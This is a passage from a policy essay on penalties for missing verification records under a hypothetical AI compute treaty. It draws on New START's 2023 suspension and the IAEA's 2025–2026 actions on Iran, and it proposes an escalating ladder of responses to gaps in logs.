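Ethereum can also collect its fines without anyone's cooperation because it already holds the deposits. States could deposit money with a neutral custodian, but a large government could afford to lose almost any deposit it would agree to make.

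### Strict liability or fault

Strict liability penalizes a party for every gap in its log, whatever the cause. The main argument for it is that the verifier can rarely know intent, and the party that runs the log is best placed to prevent failures. Because no excuse avoids the penalty, parties have a strong reason to buy a second log, a satellite phone and spare disks. The rule is also quick to apply, because nobody has to wait 14 days for an explanation and then argue about whether it is true.

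The case for fault-based penalties is strongest when someone else causes the outage. If the party with one outage every five years also suffers one act of sabotage a year, its expected outages rise from 0.2 to 1.2 a year. The highest penalty it will accept then falls from $250 million to about $42 million, below the $60 million needed to deter cheating. Strict liability would also encourage sabotage, because a rival might spend $1 million cutting a cable and cost the victim $60 million in penalties.

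Iran makes this objection about its own case. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Najafi said blaming Iran for the interruption in monitoring reversed cause and effect and punished the victim of an attack. Press TV is Iranian state media, but an American or Chinese laboratory could make the same argument after a cyberattack.

How well a fault rule works depends on the evidence of which outages were genuine. No flat penalty worked for the party with two outages a year. If honest parties can prove that 80% of their outages were genuine, this party pays for only 0.4 a year and will accept a penalty of up to $125 million. If cheaters can pass off 10% of their gaps as genuine, the penalty has to rise slightly, to about $67 million, to deter them. Any penalty between these two figures would therefore work. But if honest parties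 can prove only half of their outages genuine, the upper limit falls to $50 million and no penalty works.

Small consequences for gaps in the log should apply regardless of fault, but large ones should depend on it. A party should have to answer questions, admit inspectors and replace equipment after any long gap, since these steps are a small burden on an honest party. It should have the chance to prove an excuse before it suffers a penalty that could drive it out of the treaty.

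The treaty should also treat causing a gap separately from refusing to repair it. Iran did not choose to have its enrichment plants bombed, so it has a good case that it should not be held responsible for the initial loss of knowledge. But Iran itself decided afterwards not to report on the uranium or admit inspectors, although its fear of further attacks makes that decision easier to understand. Similarly, a sabotaged laboratory should face no penalty for the lost records, but it should still have to let inspectors take a new inventory.

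### Russia stops sending data, 2023

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers. Each side had to send the other a full update of its data twice a year and notify it when missiles moved or changed status. On February 28, 2023, Russia notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty, and it stopped sending data and notices the same day. Russia had announced the suspension, so there was no outage to investigate.

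The United States called the suspension legally invalid and answered in kind. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes the steps:

- March 30: After confirming that Russia would not send its update, the United States withheld its own.
- June 1: It stopped sending notices about its missiles and launchers.
- June 1: It revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Russia had refused American inspections since August 2022.
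- June 1: It said that it would not send flight data from its missile tests.

The department described these measures as proportionate and reversible, and offered to undo them if Russia complied. The United States stayed within the treaty's limits and kept announcing missile launches under an older agreement. It withheld details that help inspectors, but still published its total numbers of warheads and launchers that May.

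The response was quick and required no vote, but it did not restore the data. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) states that Russia was still withholding all of its data at the end of 2024. The department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. It could not rule out a small excess, because Russia had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 warheads for much of the year. Satellites could not replace Russia's declarations or the inspections in which Americans chose a missile and counted the warheads on it.

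A verifier of AI research would be in a similar position if a site stopped publishing while its power meters still worked. The verifier could probably detect a large hidden training run, but not a small excess over a limit the party was already near.

In terms of the two bounds, Russia evidently lost less by giving up American data than it gained by keeping its own secret. Withholding data in return is a weak penalty when the other side can learn much of what it wants from published figures. Under an AI treaty, laboratories on the responding side would also be glad to stop opening their own records, and might press their government to respond before it had checked why the other side's records were missing.

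New START expired in February 2026 with no successor. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) notes that this left the United States and Russia without a shared limit on long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. Six months later, the two countries were holding no talks on a replacement, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

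### The IAEA and the Security Council on Iran

Iran had much less power than Russia to resist a penalty, and other governments penalized it much more heavily. The IAEA's 35-nation board can find a state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions on any state. When the board reported Iran in 2006, the council first ordered it to halt some nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions. The 2015 nuclear deal suspended those sanctions.

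The recent steps began before the bombing:

- June 12, 2025: The board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day.
- September 27, 2025: Britain, France and Germany used a "snapback" clause in the 2015 deal to restore the UN sanctions.
- June 2026: The board told Iran to account for its enriched uranium and admit inspectors. It stopped short of reporting Iran to the council, as the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) records.
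- September 9, 2026: The board reported Iran by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against.
- September 17, 2026: Russia and China vetoed a resolution that would have kept a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions.

The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* describes the September report to the UN Security Council as the first in 20 years. The report came 454 days after the finding of non-compliance, whereas the slower process in the earlier deadline examples gave governments 20 days to respond.

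At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi urged Iran to grant access immediately (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In the quarter before the board's November meeting, the only inspections were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

The snapback clause is the most useful part of this history for treaty drafters. Normally a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto sanctions. Under the 2015 Iran deal, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could not stop them from returning. The clause worked as intended, and the sanctions are still legally in force.

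A treaty can make a penalty take effect automatically, but the states that have to apply it can still ignore it. The UN Security Council never approved the proposed members of the expert panel on the restored Iran sanctions, and a veto by Russia and China ended the panel's mandate, as the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reports. Russia regards the restored sanctions as illegal. Its delegation argues that the council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue ended when the resolution behind the nuclear deal expired in October 2025, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

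Iran also shows that severe penalties have limits. By September 2026 it had already faced sanctions and two rounds of bombing, so a report to a divided Security Council added little pressure. Its president said that month that it would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Sanctions may be more useful in negotiations than as punishment, since Iran accepted extra monitoring in 2015 partly in return for sanctions relief. That deal came nine years after the first report to the council, which would be far too late for AI research that could do serious harm within months.

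Penalties would be even harder to impose on the United States and China, the most likely members of an AI treaty. Each can veto any Security Council action, and no court or agency could compel either to open a data center. The only penalties likely to matter are those that one country can impose on the other by itself and those built into equipment before any dispute begins.

### A ladder of responses

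When responses escalate in steps, the early steps can come quickly because they do little harm if the site was not using the outage to hide anything. The timings below are for the invented site and assume the halt rule has already stopped any covered work the site cannot log.

| Step | Trigger | Consequence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The first missed checkpoint | The site says within an hour what failed and whether its agents are running | Automatic |
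| Inspection | Records still missing after 24 hours, or a gap allowance used up | Inspectors enter within 48 hours and check the log, the meters and the chips | Automatic, unless the verifier waives it |
| Adverse assumption | Inspectors cannot account for the missing hours, or the party keeps them out | The missing chip-hours count as restricted research | Automatic |
| Computing limits | No access within 72 hours of the inspection's due date, or no full explanation after 14 days | Inspectors or a gatekeeper take half of the site's 4,000 chips out of use | Automatic, unless the parties agree to waive it |
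| Suspension by other parties | 30 days without records or access | Other parties suspend some of their own duties | Each government |

The first two steps should apply whatever caused the silence. An honest party with two outages a year would usually go no further than these, so its yearly penalties would stay well below the treaty's value to it. A party that refused to open its records would move on to the later steps, and its penalties would increase the longer it stayed silent.

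Automatic steps need a trigger that one hostile government cannot fake. For the query and the inspection, it would be enough for a majority of several recipients to state that no checkpoint arrived. The steps should also be easy to reverse. If the party delivers records that pass inspection, or proves that it had an excuse, the verifier should remove the assumed chip-hours and release the chips the same day.

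The adverse assumption needs no finding of guilt because it uses the same method as the unfavorable estimates for power plants. Under the *Corfu Channel* judgment, a court would not presume that the missing hours went to forbidden research, but the parties to the treaty would have agreed in advance to count them that way. The assumption would only reduce the remaining research budget of the party with missing records, and could not justify sanctions without further evidence.

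Computing limits are the hardest step to automate. The system that assigns chips to jobs could enforce them by releasing only 2,000 chips until the verifier signed off. But the equipment is inside the party's own territory, and a state that has decided to defy the treaty can bypass or remove it. It would have to do so actively, though, and a power meter that showed 4,000 chips at work would be much clearer evidence of defiance than a missing record, which a broken cable could cause.

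The verifier should skip the lower steps and go straight to limits on the party's computing if the power meter shows that the party has broken the halt rule. It should do the same if the party signs two contradictory checkpoints and cannot show within a day that a hardware fault, such as a flipped bit, was to blame.

Governments should make the final decision on suspension themselves, because suspension could restart the race that the treaty was meant to restrain. They can begin by suspending the duties that matter least to safety. The United States withheld data from Russia but kept its warheads within the limit. A party to an AI treaty could similarly stop showing the offender the contents of its records while still publishing checkpoints and obeying the research limits. If the offender returned to compliance, it could use the checkpoints to verify the records from the whole dispute.
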